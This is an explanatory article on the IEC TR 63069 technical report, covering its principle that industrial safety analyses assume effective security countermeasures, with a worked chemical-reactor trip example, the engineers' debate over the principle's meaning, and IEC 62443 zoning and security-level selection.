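# The security-environment principle of IEC TR 63069: assuming effective security when analysing industrial safety functions

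## Functional safety, industrial security and the origin of the report

IEC TR 63069 is a technical report, issued in May 2019, that explains how to apply two families of industrial standards together at the same plant. IEC 61508 covers the electronic systems that shut down a machine or a process before it injures somebody. IEC 62443 covers defending industrial control systems against attack. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a Geneva organisation that prepares international standards for electrical and electronic technology, publishes the report and both families. According to the introduction to IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), many guides to safety and to security already existed for particular sectors, but they did not always define "safety" and "security" the same way, and industry wanted a generic guide that covered both.

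The report's main advice is that safety engineers evaluate the plant's safety functions on the assumption that the security measures around them work, and that security specialists choose measures that do not degrade those functions. How each profession works on its own helps explain why this advice is needed.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly when needed. For example, a system that detects rising pressure in a vessel and closes a valve protects people only if it acts in time. A thick vessel wall also protects people, but this is not functional safety because the wall does not have to act.

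The unit of analysis is the safety function, an automatic action that brings a plant or machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified hazard arises. CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), the European edition of the same text, gives two examples from IEC 61508, switching a motor off and preventing a motor from starting. The sensors, logic and actuators that carry out safety functions make up the safety system. CENELEC also includes supporting services such as the power supply, and a person can be part of the system too, for instance an operator who reads a value on a screen and acts on it.

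In an example plant, an ordinary control system keeps the pressure in a chemical reactor steady by continuously adjusting flows and cooling. A separate high-pressure trip acts only when the pressure passes a limit. Three pressure transmitters send readings to a safety controller. When two of the three read above the limit, the controller cuts the power to a shut-off valve on the feed line, and a spring closes the valve. Engineers can change the safety controller's program and the trip limit from an engineering workstation. The controller also sends its status over a data link to the ordinary control system, so that operators can see it on their screens.

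How reliable does this trip have to be? Under IEC 61508, engineers answer with a hazard and risk analysis, in which they identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each and set the reliability that each safety function must reach. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the cooling fails and the pressure runs past the limit once in 10 years, and that the company will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 5,000 years. The trip then has to work on all but 1 in 500 of the occasions that call for it:

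(1/5,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 0.002

This number is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a safety function fails when the plant calls on it. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL). For safety functions that face no more than about one demand a year, the bands are these:

| Level | Average PFD | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
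| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor trip needs SIL 2. Engineers next check whether the design meets that target, using the failure rates of its parts. Suppose hidden faults that would stop the valve closing occur at a rate of 0.003 per year, and technicians test the valve once a year. A fault goes undetected for half a year on average, so the valve contributes about 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015 to the probability that the trip fails when needed. A failure in the transmitters, controller or valve disables the trip, so engineers add their contributions. If the transmitters contribute 0.0002 and the controller 0.0001, the total is 0.0018, just under the 0.002 allowed.

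A SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a piece of equipment. According to CENELEC, a manufacturer who sells a "SIL 3 controller" is claiming that the controller can support safety functions up to SIL 3. A function that combines this controller with a poor valve may reach only SIL 1.

Some failures are hard to quantify this way. Engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as wear and corrosion, from systematic failures, which come from design or programming. CENELEC says engineers should count both when they determine safety integrity, but acknowledges that many of the factors involved allow only a qualitative judgement. Its examples are hardware failures, software faults and electrical interference, none of which is intentional. A valve is no more likely to stick because somebody knows it is important. But a person at the engineering workstation who wants the vessel to burst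 can raise the trip limit without damaging any component. The trip would then never occur, and the figure of 0.0018 would not reflect this.

### Industrial security

In IEC 62443, risk means expected loss, stated as how likely it is that a given threat will take advantage of a given vulnerability and lead to a given outcome. CENELEC prints this definition next to the one from IEC 61508. A threat is a potential for a breach of security, and a vulnerability is a weakness in design, operation or management that an attacker could use. The security counterpart to the hazard and risk analysis is the threat-risk assessment, which identifies threats and vulnerabilities and leads to a choice of countermeasures. A countermeasure is any device, procedure or technique that reduces a threat, a vulnerability or the harm from an attack. Examples include firewalls, locked cabinets and a rule that two people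 must approve a program change.

Specialists do not assess a plant as one lump. They divide it into zones, each a group of assets with common security requirements, and conduits, the controlled communication paths between zones. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), part 3-2 of the series, lays down the order of work:

1. Define the system under consideration.
2. Divide it into zones and conduits.
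3. Assess the risk for each zone and each conduit.
4. Set a target security level for each.
5. Document the security requirements.

At the reactor, the transmitters, safety controller, valve and engineering workstation could form one zone and the ordinary control system another. The data link between the zones would then be a conduit, and a sensible countermeasure on it would allow status messages out of the safety zone but block all incoming traffic. Whether the workstation belongs in the safety zone is debatable, because engineers carry files to it and may want to access it remotely.

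A security level is a grade from 1 to 4, based on how strong an attacker the zone has to resist. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by someone with simple means and few resources. At level 3, the attacker has sophisticated means and knows industrial control systems. At level 4, the attacker also has large resources and strong motivation.

The two scales look alike, which can mislead newcomers. SIL 2 means fewer than one failure in a hundred demands. Security level 2 describes an attacker but does not specify how often that attacker will try or succeed. The scales have no common unit, so an engineer cannot include a security level in the sum that produced 0.0018.

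### Why the two standards met

For a long time the two professions could mostly ignore each other, because few outsiders could reach the equipment. Control networks were physically and logically separate from office networks. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on operational technology (the computers and networks that run physical processes), describes how that separation wore away. Companies added connections to run plants remotely, to feed process data into maintenance forecasts, and to let suppliers service their equipment from a distance.

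The equipment those connections reached was not ready for them. Vardhan and colleagues point out that manufacturers designed older controllers for availability and predictable timing, and that plants commonly keep them in service for 15 to 25 years, well past the end of vendor support. Several common industrial protocols, including Modbus, have no built-in authentication, so a device accepts a correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Patching is also harder than in an office, because pausing a control loop for a security update can spoil the product or leave the process in an unsafe state.

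One incident on the survey's list bears directly on the reactor example. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Attackers had already shown that isolation alone does not guarantee a network's security. They used USB drives to get Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in 2010, into a network with no outside connection.

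IEC's committees had noticed the problem before Triton. According to IEC, the parts of IEC 61508 published in 2010 took into account that security can affect functional safety. Concern then grew in Technical Committee 65 (TC 65), which is responsible for industrial-process measurement, control and automation. Its members saw control systems becoming connected, often wirelessly, at every scale from single sensors to whole plants and grids, and worried about how a security incident could affect a safety function. They asked, "How to design and manage safety and security – in cooperation, integrated, or separate system?"

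With separate systems, the safety team and the security team at the reactor would each finish their own analysis and might never compare them. An integrated approach would cover the corroded valve and the malicious engineer in a single analysis, as two causes of the same burst vessel. Cooperation is a middle course in which each team keeps its own method and the two agree on what they pass to each other. IEC TR 63069 favours cooperation, though engineers inside and outside the committees continued to dispute the choice.

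### What kind of document it is

TC 65 gave the work to its working group 20. The group's title includes the phrase "Framework to bridge the requirements for safety and security", according to *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2021) from DIN, the German standards institute. A working group consists of experts who develop new documents or maintain existing ones. National committees nominate them, but under the rules in IEC's *Good Working Practice* (2023), the experts contribute their own expertise and do not represent their country's position.

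The group's output is a technical report, which is informative and not binding. According to IEC's foreword, a committee may propose a technical report when it has collected material of a different kind from what an international standard normally contains, for example on the "state of the art". A company can comply with IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 while ignoring IEC TR 63069, unless a contract, a regulator or another standard makes the report binding. IEC does encourage the writers of sector standards to refer to it, and allows its use in any sector that applies both families of standards.

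IEC published the first edition on 20 May 2019 and sells it for 210 Swiss francs. The report lists its intended readers as plant owners, integrators who assemble control systems, product suppliers, service providers who operate and maintain plants, and the authorities that assess and audit them. These groups include nearly everyone who could be responsible for the reactor trip during its life, which fits a report about handing results from one party to another.

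About 13 of the 30 pages cover terminology, because words such as "risk" have different definitions in safety and security. The working group tagged such words to show which sense was meant, and borrowed existing definitions wherever possible. The list of terms in CENELEC has 39 entries, of which 36 come from existing documents, mostly from the two families of standards. The three new terms are "safety domain" and "security domain", for the work that each profession does under its own standard, and "security environment", for the protected area assumed in the safety analysis.

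The rest is brief:

- Clause 4 describes the functions of a control system and introduces the security environment.
- Clause 5 contains the guiding principles. It begins on the same page as clause 6, so the principles take up less than a page.
- Clause 6 recommends activities for each stage of the life cycle, under the heading of "co-engineering".
- Clause 7 deals with risk assessment, including trade-offs between safety and security and the threat-risk assessment.
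- Clause 8 deals with readiness for security incidents and the handling of them.

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation, approved the text without changes on 27 January 2020 and published it that February, according to the cover page of its edition. A German edition followed in May 2021.

### Current status and revision

The 2019 edition is still in force, and a catalogue entry for IEC's report lists its status as "Published". IEC gave it a stability date of 2026. The committee undertook to leave the contents unchanged until then, when it must reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw them. In Europe, CENELEC concluded its review on 20 February 2026 with a decision to confirm.

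A successor nevertheless seems to be in preparation. DIN's *Framework for safety and security*, a project begun on 25 April 2025, has the planned number DIN IEC/TS 63069, where TS stands for technical specification. According to its abstract, it will give "requirements and recommendations" on applying the two families, whereas the 2019 report offers explanation and guidance. DIN does not state that the specification will replace the report, but the shared number suggests it will. If it does, advice that companies may now ignore could become requirements that auditors can check. In January 2025, IEC withdrew a related document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), an 18-page specification on coordinating the two disciplines throughout the life of a control system.

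IEC 61508 is also under revision. Part 1 of the new edition went out for a committee vote in 2025, and DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) invited German comments on the draft until 28 January 2026. Outside the hazard and risk analysis, the draft of part 2 sets no requirements for malevolent action. It refers readers to IEC 62443 for security and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety with security. The new edition may therefore refer readers to a report that IEC is already preparing to replace.

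## What the principle says and how it can be read

IEC TR 63069 depends on one new term, the security environment, and on a guiding principle about what safety engineers may assume inside it. Both are short, but engineers who read them closely have disagreed about what they mean, and a member of the working group has conceded that part of the wording could have been better.

### The definition and clause 4.2

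Clause 3.1.5 of IEC's report defines a security environment as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Clause 4.2 says more. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld who had followed the drafts for years, quoted it on a mailing list for system-safety engineers in January 2019, four months before publication. According to Ladkin (2019), in the thread *IEC TR 63069*, the clause describes the environment as "the overall collection of countermeasures required to ensure an efficiently protected environment" in which the safety functions operate. The collection includes, but is not limited to, three groups:

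- **Countermeasures at the perimeter.** At the reactor, these could include the filter that blocks incoming traffic on the data link, and the lock on the equipment room.
- **Countermeasures between functional units.** The safety controller might demand proof of identity before it accepts a new program from the engineering workstation.
- **Countermeasures at the units themselves.** A key switch on the controller could block all program changes until somebody turns it by hand.

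The last two groups matter because the attacker may already be inside. The report's list of terms includes the "inside attack", in which a person with legitimate access uses it in an unapproved way. A filter on the data link would not stop the malicious engineer who raises the trip limit, for example.

Three notes follow the list. According to one, the countermeasures need not exist only for the safety functions, so the filter on the data link may also protect production data. According to another, a security environment is not the same as a zone in IEC 62443, so a single environment could include the reactor's safety zone, the conduit and part of the ordinary control system. The remaining note allows defence in depth, meaning several countermeasures placed one behind another so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the next.

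### The three guiding principles

Clause 5 contains three principles. Bruce Hunter, a member of working group 20, explained them on the same mailing list a few weeks after publication, stressing that he spoke only for himself. With the purposes that Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, gives them, they are:

1. **Protection of safety implementations.** Countermeasures protect the safety functions from attack.
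2. **Protection of security implementations.** Safety functions must not open a way around the countermeasures, as an emergency password might.
3. **Compatibility of implementations.** Countermeasures must not impair the safety functions, as an expired certificate would if it locked an operator out.

Most of the dispute concerns the principle called "protection of safety implementations", which consists of two sentences. One is for security specialists: "Security countermeasures should effectively prevent or guard against adverse impacts of threats" to safety systems and their safety functions. The other is for safety engineers: "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures." In *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, written a week after the technical report was published, Ladkin (2019) found nothing wrong with the first sentence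 but a lot wrong with the second.

Somebody has to check that the countermeasures at a plant are good enough before assuming that they work, because a recommendation that they should work does not establish that they do. Neither sentence specifies who should do this check. The two readings of the principle differ over whether safety engineers need to care who does it.

### The strict reading

On the strict reading, safety engineers leave attacks out of their analysis entirely. For the reactor, they add up the contributions of the transmitters, the controller and the valve to get a final figure of 0.0018, and leave the malicious engineer to the security specialists.

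Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, took the draft to mean this, and gave an example of where it could lead. A control computer stands in one building and the turbine or generator it controls in another, which limits the damage if the machine destroys itself. Cables run between the buildings, perhaps with repeaters to boost the signal. The communication engineers know that electrical noise can corrupt messages, so they add a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from the message that lets the receiver detect accidental changes. Since they may assume that everything they handle is secure, they see no need to encrypt. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept messages and replace them with his own. The check does not detect this, because he can recalculate it to match the false message.

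A defender of the strict reading could reply that the threat-risk assessment should cover the repeater, and that encryption on the cable would be a countermeasure between functional units, which clause 4.2 includes. On this view, the safety engineers were right to leave encryption to the security specialists. But this works only if the specialists assess the link while its designers can still change it. Once the engineers have fixed the message format and bought the equipment, adding encryption may be expensive or impossible.

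Ladkin also asked whether anyone on the list knew of a real civilian safety system with an impenetrable security environment. He argued that standards should reflect the state of the art, and that if such systems are not common, a standards document should not recommend an architecture that depends on an impenetrable environment.

The strict division has practical advantages. Each profession can use its own methods, and a product developer can finish work without knowing which plant will use the product. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes communication standards for automation, comes close to this division in a specification for safety-related communication. The specification contains no security requirements, and compliance testers assume that the underlying mechanisms already provide adequate security, but it calls for a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the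 final application. The protocol's designers can therefore ignore attacks, because someone else must consider them later.

### The assurance reading

Hunter understands "assumption" differently. He thinks the working group meant to reinforce an accepted rule, that a system is not safe unless it is secure. On his reading, security specialists have to work with safety engineers until the engineers are assured that the countermeasures have minimised the risk to the safety system. Safety engineering then goes ahead on that basis, which Hunter says is why the word "assumption" appears. At the reactor, the safety team would not write down 0.0018 until the security team had explained which countermeasures protect the workstation and why it considers them sufficient.

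According to Hunter, the safety team has to make an assumption about security because nobody can estimate the chance of an attack well enough to include it in the safety calculation. The defenders do not know all the vulnerabilities in the system or how skilled a determined attacker will be, and new vulnerabilities and methods of attack appear after the assessment is complete. When engineers who build fault trees (diagrams that trace a dangerous failure back to its possible causes) cannot establish the probability that an element fails, they cautiously set it to 1, meaning certain failure, and rely on other elements.

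Under this rule, the reactor trip would count as useless. If an attacker is certain to have raised the trip limit, the probability that the trip fails on demand is 1, and a better valve would not change that. The same would apply to any other safety function an attacker could reach through software. David Mentré, another contributor to the list, had raised the point about railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. An attacker who could overwrite its software could make it do anything, so he asked how anyone could build a safe device without assuming effective countermeasures.

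Ladkin (2019), in the same thread, called the railway a rotten example because IEC TR 63069 is for industrial plant, and railway equipment is spread across the country, where nobody can fence it off like a chemical reactor and its control system. This is a fair complaint about the example, but it does not answer Mentré's question, which applies equally to the reactor. A trip that runs on software depends on nobody having changed the software. Some assumption about security seems unavoidable, and the remaining dispute is about what must happen before an engineer is entitled to make it.

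Hunter himself points out a weakness in the assurance reading. Security specialists cannot show that countermeasures work as conclusively as safety engineers can show that a safety function works. The reactor trip's 0.0018 is 0.0002 below its limit of 0.002, so the trip misses its target if attacks would disable it on more than about 1 in 5,000 of the occasions that call for it. Hunter's security colleagues could describe the countermeasures and give good reasons for trusting them, but they could not honestly certify a number that small. The safety team's figure would therefore depend on an assurance less precise than the figure itself.

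### Which reading did the working group intend?

Hunter granted that the sentence on assumption "may have been phrased better" and noted that wording in consensus documents is often a compromise. Ladkin replied the same day that for some of Hunter's colleagues in the group "the intended meaning is exactly what is written". He said these members believed that safety evaluation and cybersecurity evaluation had nothing to do with each other and should stay that way.

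This is an opponent's account of what unnamed people think, so it deserves some caution, but there is other evidence that the strict view had supporters. By May 2019 there were two competing proposals for the next edition of IEC 61508. Ladkin's would have changed two recommendations into requirements, so that engineers had to consider cybersecurity vulnerabilities during the hazard and risk analysis. The other would have excluded cybersecurity analysis from IEC 61508 in general and from the hazard and risk analysis in particular. So at least one person involved in the revision wanted a complete separation written into the binding standard.

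Ladkin suspected that the attitude came partly from the culture of the process industries. Safety people there are engineers who know fault trees. Security people traditionally carry radios and flashlights, keep guard dogs, and check fences and locks. He thought both groups find it hard to accommodate newcomers who talk about buffer overflows.

The text supports Hunter's reading. The working group titled clause 6 as recommendations for "co-engineering", and one of its figures is called "Safety and security interaction". More importantly, the strict reading makes the principle of compatibility impossible to apply. Matthew Squair (2019), in the thread *IEC TR 63069*, asked how security engineers would know which countermeasures might harm a system's safety if the safety engineers were ignoring security. Ladkin made a similar point in the same thread, using an airport as an example. An engineer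 who cares only about keeping the vending machines available wants the terminal open day and night, while a security engineer wants it open only when a guard is on duty. If the two never have to compare their requirements, nobody resolves the contradiction.

The definition of a countermeasure also fits poorly with the strict reading. In IEC's report it includes measures that only discover and report an attack so that somebody can take corrective action. An alarm that detects a changed trip limit within an hour is an effective countermeasure by this definition, even though the trip is useless during that hour. Attacks can therefore still reach a safety function when every countermeasure in the environment works as its designers intended, but an engineer who leaves attacks out of the analysis needs them never to do so.

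This evidence suggests that a company using the report should follow the assurance reading, because the rest of the report makes little sense without it, although it doesn't prove what the members had in mind when they agreed on the sentence. Later guidance from BSI, the British standards body, goes further. Its *Technical Guide* (2025) lists IEC TR 63069 among the literature its experts considered, and warns that "Perfect functional safety and cybersecurity can never be assumed". BSI wants teams to record their assumptions and have each team test the other's. It therefore expects safety engineers to question the assurance that, in Hunter's account, they receive from the specialists.

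### A place, a set or a state of affairs

The security assumption is hard to understand partly because it is unclear what a security environment is. Ladkin asked whether an "area of consideration" was a geographical location or a geometrical figure laid over the ground.

Parts of clause 4.2 suggest that the security environment is a place, since it has perimeters and contains functional units. This reading is hard to apply to a plant that allows remote access. If a supplier's technician in another city connects a laptop to the engineering workstation, it is unclear whether the laptop is inside the environment. IEC 62443 defines a zone, but the notes say that the environment is not a zone.

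The phrase "overall collection" suggests a set. Ladkin quotes one of the report's authors as saying that all the countermeasures defined in the threat-risk assessment make up the environment. Ladkin objected that a set has no perimeter, and wondered whether the authors were using the term sometimes for a collection of measures and sometimes for a zone. A worse problem is that a set does not change when its members stop working. If a technician switches off the filter on the data link and forgets to switch it on again, the filter is still in the set.

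The words "in place and effective" suggest a state of affairs, which is the meaning the guiding principle needs, because an assumption must be something that can be true or false. An engineer can assume that the countermeasures around the reactor work, but can't assume a place or a list. The place and the list are still useful for specifying which part of the plant the claim covers and which countermeasures it concerns. The working group seems to have combined a boundary, a list and a claim in a single term.

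If the security environment is a state of affairs, it can end. Security specialists cannot build it once and hand it over, because it ceases to exist when somebody disables the filter, even if the documents still describe it.

The word "relevant" in the definition creates another problem. If the relevant countermeasures are those in the threat-risk assessment, an environment can satisfy the definition even if it has a serious vulnerability because nobody thought of the countermeasure it needed. Ladkin complained that the report doesn't suggest checking the assessment for completeness.

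### Thomas's objection

Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, pointed out in a message to the thread *IEC TR 63069* (2019) that "ensure" is a strong verb. An environment that ensures protection is one in which no security vulnerability could affect safety. Thomas thought that everybody would like to have such an environment, but that the definition did not help anyone to build one or to prove that they had. He wrote that he could define a "magic money tree". He also asked what the word "efficiently" was supposed to add.

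The complaint that the definition does not help in building a security environment is not very damaging, because definitions do not normally come with instructions. The definition of SIL 2, for example, does not explain how to build a shut-off valve. Hunter notes that the report relies on IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 for its requirements, and IEC 62443 sets out how to divide a plant and choose countermeasures for it.

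The complaint about proof is more serious. An engineer who claims SIL 2 can cite failure rates and test intervals, and a colleague can check the calculation. There is no comparable test for "effective", and the definition does not say how effective a countermeasure must be or against whom. The definition also makes the security assumption look safer than it is. Countermeasures inside a security environment are effective by definition, so the difficulty is in showing that the reactor is in such an environment.

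Both critics maintained their objections after the report was published. At a safety symposium in York in February 2020, Ladkin's *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020) called the security environment an "overly-strong notion", and Thomas's *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (2020) called the report "a misleading guide" to the cybersecurity that safety-critical systems need.

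### The ETSI definition

Ladkin preferred a definition of "security environment" from ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications. The definition is part of a method for finding the threats to a system and choosing countermeasures. A security environment describes the security aspects of the surroundings in which somebody intends to use an asset. The description must cover assumptions, assets, threats and threat agents (the specific means of carrying out threats), and any security policies that apply. Ladkin quoted the 2017 edition, and the current one, ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2025), keeps the same four headings.

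ETSI offers a checklist for writing this down. For the reactor trip, some of the entries might be these:

| Heading | Possible entries for the reactor trip |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The safety controller stands in a locked room. Its only outside connection is the data link to the ordinary control system. |
| Assets | Transmitters, safety controller, valve and engineering workstation, with the data they exchange |
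| Threats | Somebody raises the trip limit. Somebody replaces the pressure readings with false ones. |
| Threat agents | A stolen workstation password; malware on an engineer's USB drive |
| Security policies | Two people approve every program change. |

ETSI uses the term "security environment" differently from IEC TR 63069. In IEC TR 63069, a security environment protects the safety functions, so a badly defended plant does not have one. ETSI's definition includes the threats, so every plant has a security environment, however badly defended it is. This definition cannot be read to mean that security is taken care of, and ETSI's method starts from the opposite assumption, that every asset has weaknesses.

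This changes what a safety engineer can assume. With the checklist, the engineer would assume that the countermeasures protect the trip against a stolen password and an infected USB drive. If somebody later asks about a supplier who delivers a controller with altered software, the engineer can see that this threat is not on the list, so the assumption does not cover it. IEC's definition has no list to check. Ladkin concluded that under ETSI's definition a safety engineer cannot simply assume security, because there may always be a threat that nobody listed.

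The list does not show that the countermeasures stop the threats on it. Ladkin suggested checking this with BAN logic, a formal method for reasoning about whether the parties to a communication can trust what they receive, but admitted that it is not easy to use. Writing the list also does not reveal threats that are still unknown.

ETSI also lets an analyst faced with too many possible points of attack assign some of them to the wider environment, outside the analysis, but only if the analyst can show that this does no harm there and that somebody has carried out a reasonable risk analysis of that environment. Safety engineers who assume effective security similarly treat attacks as somebody else's concern when they leave them to the security specialists. A similar condition in IEC TR 63069 would have settled the argument between Hunter and his colleagues, since the safety team could then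 have relied on the countermeasures only after somebody had analysed them.

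## Building the security environment before the safety analysis

IEC 62443-3-2 sets out the kind of analysis that safety engineers would need before relying on the countermeasures. Security specialists define the system, add countermeasures until the remaining risk is tolerable, and document the system's security requirements. They then ask the plant's management to approve the result.

Citing the first reported attack on a safety system, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) argued in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* that such systems need security measures, because an attack can otherwise invalidate the argument that a plant is safe. At the outset, security specialists do not know what the safety functions are for, and safety engineers have to tell them. This complicates the obvious order of finishing the security work and then analysing safety.

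### What the safety team supplies first

In their initial assessment, the specialists set the probability of a successful attack to 1 and consider only how bad the consequences would be, according to ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a guide to applying the standard. The guide also describes a method from Idaho National Laboratory that similarly starts by assuming that anybody who targets a critical system can and will sabotage it.

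The security specialists first assume that every attack succeeds, which shows them what needs protection. Once that protection exists, the safety engineers assume that no attack succeeds. These assumptions are compatible because they apply at different stages.

For the worst consequences, IEC 62443-3-2 refers the specialists to the plant's hazard analysis and functional-safety assessments. A network specialist at the reactor can see that the safety controller accepts commands from the workstation, but not that a changed number in its program could burst a vessel. For each safety function, the safety team would have to explain:

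- **What the function does and which equipment it uses.** For the trip, this means three transmitters, the safety controller and the shut-off valve.
- **What happens if it fails to act.** The vessel bursts and may kill somebody.
- **What happens if it acts at the wrong time.** The valve cuts off the feed and production stops. Srinivasan and Karimi (2025), in *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, record that the Triton attack ended in an accidental shutdown.
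- **What else has to go wrong.** A raised trip limit hurts nobody while the pressure is normal. An attacker who can also switch off the cooling does not have to wait for it to fail, so the cooling controls belong in the security assessment too.

The last item is easy to miss. Hollerer et al. (2022) warn that methods that consider only security may fail to examine how threats and safety functions affect each other.

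The expected successor to IEC TR 63069 makes the order explicit. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a set of training slides by the safety engineer Ian Gibson, follows the sequence in the committee draft, which may still change:

1. Define the system.
2. Carry out the hazard and risk analysis.
3. Assign the safety functions to layers of protection.
4. Make the initial security assessment.
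5. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
6. Write the initial safety requirements.
7. If the initial risk is too high, make a detailed security assessment.
8. Combine the security and safety requirements, and go back if they conflict.

Gibson places the first steps late in preliminary engineering, before the company freezes its cost and schedule estimates. Control, safety and security engineers take part, along with people who know the process and its operation.

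This sequence is consistent with the guiding principle because engineers can identify a hazard and its consequences without assuming anything about security. They need to assume effective security when they estimate probabilities. Even the figure of one cooling failure in 10 years is valid only if nobody switches the cooling off on purpose, so the reactor's SIL 2 target remains provisional until the security work is done.

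### Drawing the zones

The specialists draw the perimeter of the system and list every point where someone could gain access to it. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance recommends a wide perimeter, from the sensors and valves up to the interface with the office network, including any cloud service that does part of the plant's work. At the reactor, the access points would include the workstation's USB ports, any remote connection for suppliers and the door of the equipment room.

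Under IEC 62443-3-2, safety equipment should have zones of its own. ISA, the International Society of Automation, which sells the standard alongside IEC, lists this separation as a distinct step. If the specialists cannot separate the safety equipment, they should treat the whole zone as safety-related. Laptops and other devices that connect temporarily also belong in separate zones, as do wireless devices and devices that connect through outside networks. For the reactor, the result could look like this:

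- **Safety zone:** the transmitters, safety controller and shut-off valve.
- **Safety engineering zone:** the workstation that can change the program and the trip limit.
- **Control zone:** the ordinary control system, with the cooling controls and the operators' screens.
- **Temporary zone:** maintenance laptops and USB drives.
- **Remote zone:** the computers from which suppliers service the ordinary control system.

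The one-way data link is the conduit between the safety and control zones. Another conduit joins the workstation to the safety controller, and technicians connect it only for an approved change. Files from the temporary zone pass through a scanning station before reaching the workstation. The remote zone has no conduit to the workstation, so a supplier who wants to change the trip has to come to the plant.

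The workstation is better placed in a separate zone from the safety controller, although the two could share one because both can affect the trip. The Triton attackers reached the safety controller through an engineering workstation. With a conduit between the two zones, the specialists can add countermeasures there against an attacker who has already taken over the workstation.

The reactor has what Srinivasan and Karimi call an interfaced architecture, in which separate controllers exchange data over a link. They report that companies increasingly choose cheaper designs in which ordinary control and safety share a network or even a single controller. If they share a controller, the rule about inseparable equipment makes the whole zone safety-related, so the ordinary control functions must meet the safety zone's security level. The company may then spend some of the money it saved on securing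 functions that would otherwise have needed less protection.

### Choosing a security level

The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance shows how to derive a target security level from the reduction in likelihood that the company needs. Its example assumes that each level makes a successful attack about ten times less likely. Suppose that, without countermeasures, attackers would burst the vessel once in 10 years, and that the company tolerates one burst in 5,000 years:

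(1/10 per year) ÷ (1/5,000 per year) = 500

Level 2 would reduce the likelihood by a factor of 100 and level 3 by a factor of 1,000, so the safety zone needs level 3. This result is sensitive to the estimated rate of successful attacks. If attackers would succeed only once in 100 years, the company needs to reduce the likelihood only by a factor of 50, and level 2 is enough.

The calculation also allows attacks to cause all of the 0.0002 bursts tolerated per year, although accidental failures of the trip already account for 0.00018 of them (0.1 × 0.0018). If attacks have to fit into the remainder, the factor is 5,000 and the result is level 4. Nobody has good data on how often attackers would succeed or on the factor of ten, so the calculation cannot settle the choice.

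A description of the attacker gives a better justification. Srinivasan and Karimi report that the Triton attackers communicated with the safety controller in a proprietary protocol, which suggests that they had studied this type of equipment. That fits the description of level 3. Choosing level 2 would leave out a kind of attacker who has already struck a petrochemical plant. The Triton attackers may well also have had large resources, which is an argument for level 4. A company that chooses level 3 for the safety zone and the workstation should therefore record that it has excluded the level 4 attacker.

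In the worksheets that the guide reproduces, level 1 requires the control system to identify its users, and level 2 requires it to tell them apart. Level 3 also requires people who log in over an untrusted network to give a second proof of identity, in addition to a password for example. Level 4 extends this to every network. The reactor's workstation has no remote connection, so the requirement added at level 3 would never apply to it. IEC 62443-3-2 lets specialists set a separate target for each type of requirement, so they could choose level 4 for identifying users and a lower level for keeping pressure readings confidential.

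### Selecting and verifying countermeasures

In the detailed assessment, the specialists list threats and vulnerabilities and estimate the risk from each threat without countermeasures. They then credit the existing countermeasures, and if the remaining risk is still too high, they add more and estimate it again. Arranged under the three groups in clause 4.2 of IEC TR 63069, the result for the reactor might be:

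| Threat | At the perimeter | Between units | At the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen workstation password | No remote connection; locked room | Second proof of identity before a program change | Key switch on the safety controller |
| Malware on a USB drive | Scanning station | Controller accepts only approved programs | Key switch on the safety controller |
| Engineer who raises the trip limit | None | Second person approves every change | Supervisor keeps the key; alarm reports a changed limit |
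| False reading from one transmitter | Entry control at the gate | Controller compares three readings | Locked transmitter housing |
| New controller with altered software | None | None | None |

The specialists also check whether the chosen equipment is capable of the target security level. This check covers the equipment's features, which help only if people use them properly. For example, a supervisor who leaves the key in the switch disables the last countermeasure in the first two rows. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance warns that technical measures are ineffective without adequate procedures to sustain them.

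Testing comes closer to showing that the countermeasures work. Testers can send malformed messages to the equipment, flood it with traffic or try to break in. But the guide advises against most of these tests while the plant is running, so they usually have to take place before start-up or during a maintenance shutdown.

When safety engineers analyse the design of a new plant, the security environment exists only on paper, so there are no test results for it. The assumption that security is effective starts as a forecast, which the company should confirm by testing before it puts anything into the reactor.

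### Insiders and the perimeter

BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), the guide that warns against assuming perfect security, consists of 24 cards. Each describes a common assumption, explains why it is dangerous and lists signs that a company needs to improve. The cards were not peer reviewed and give the views of a drafting panel that included StJohn-Green, but several describe ways the reactor's security environment could fail.

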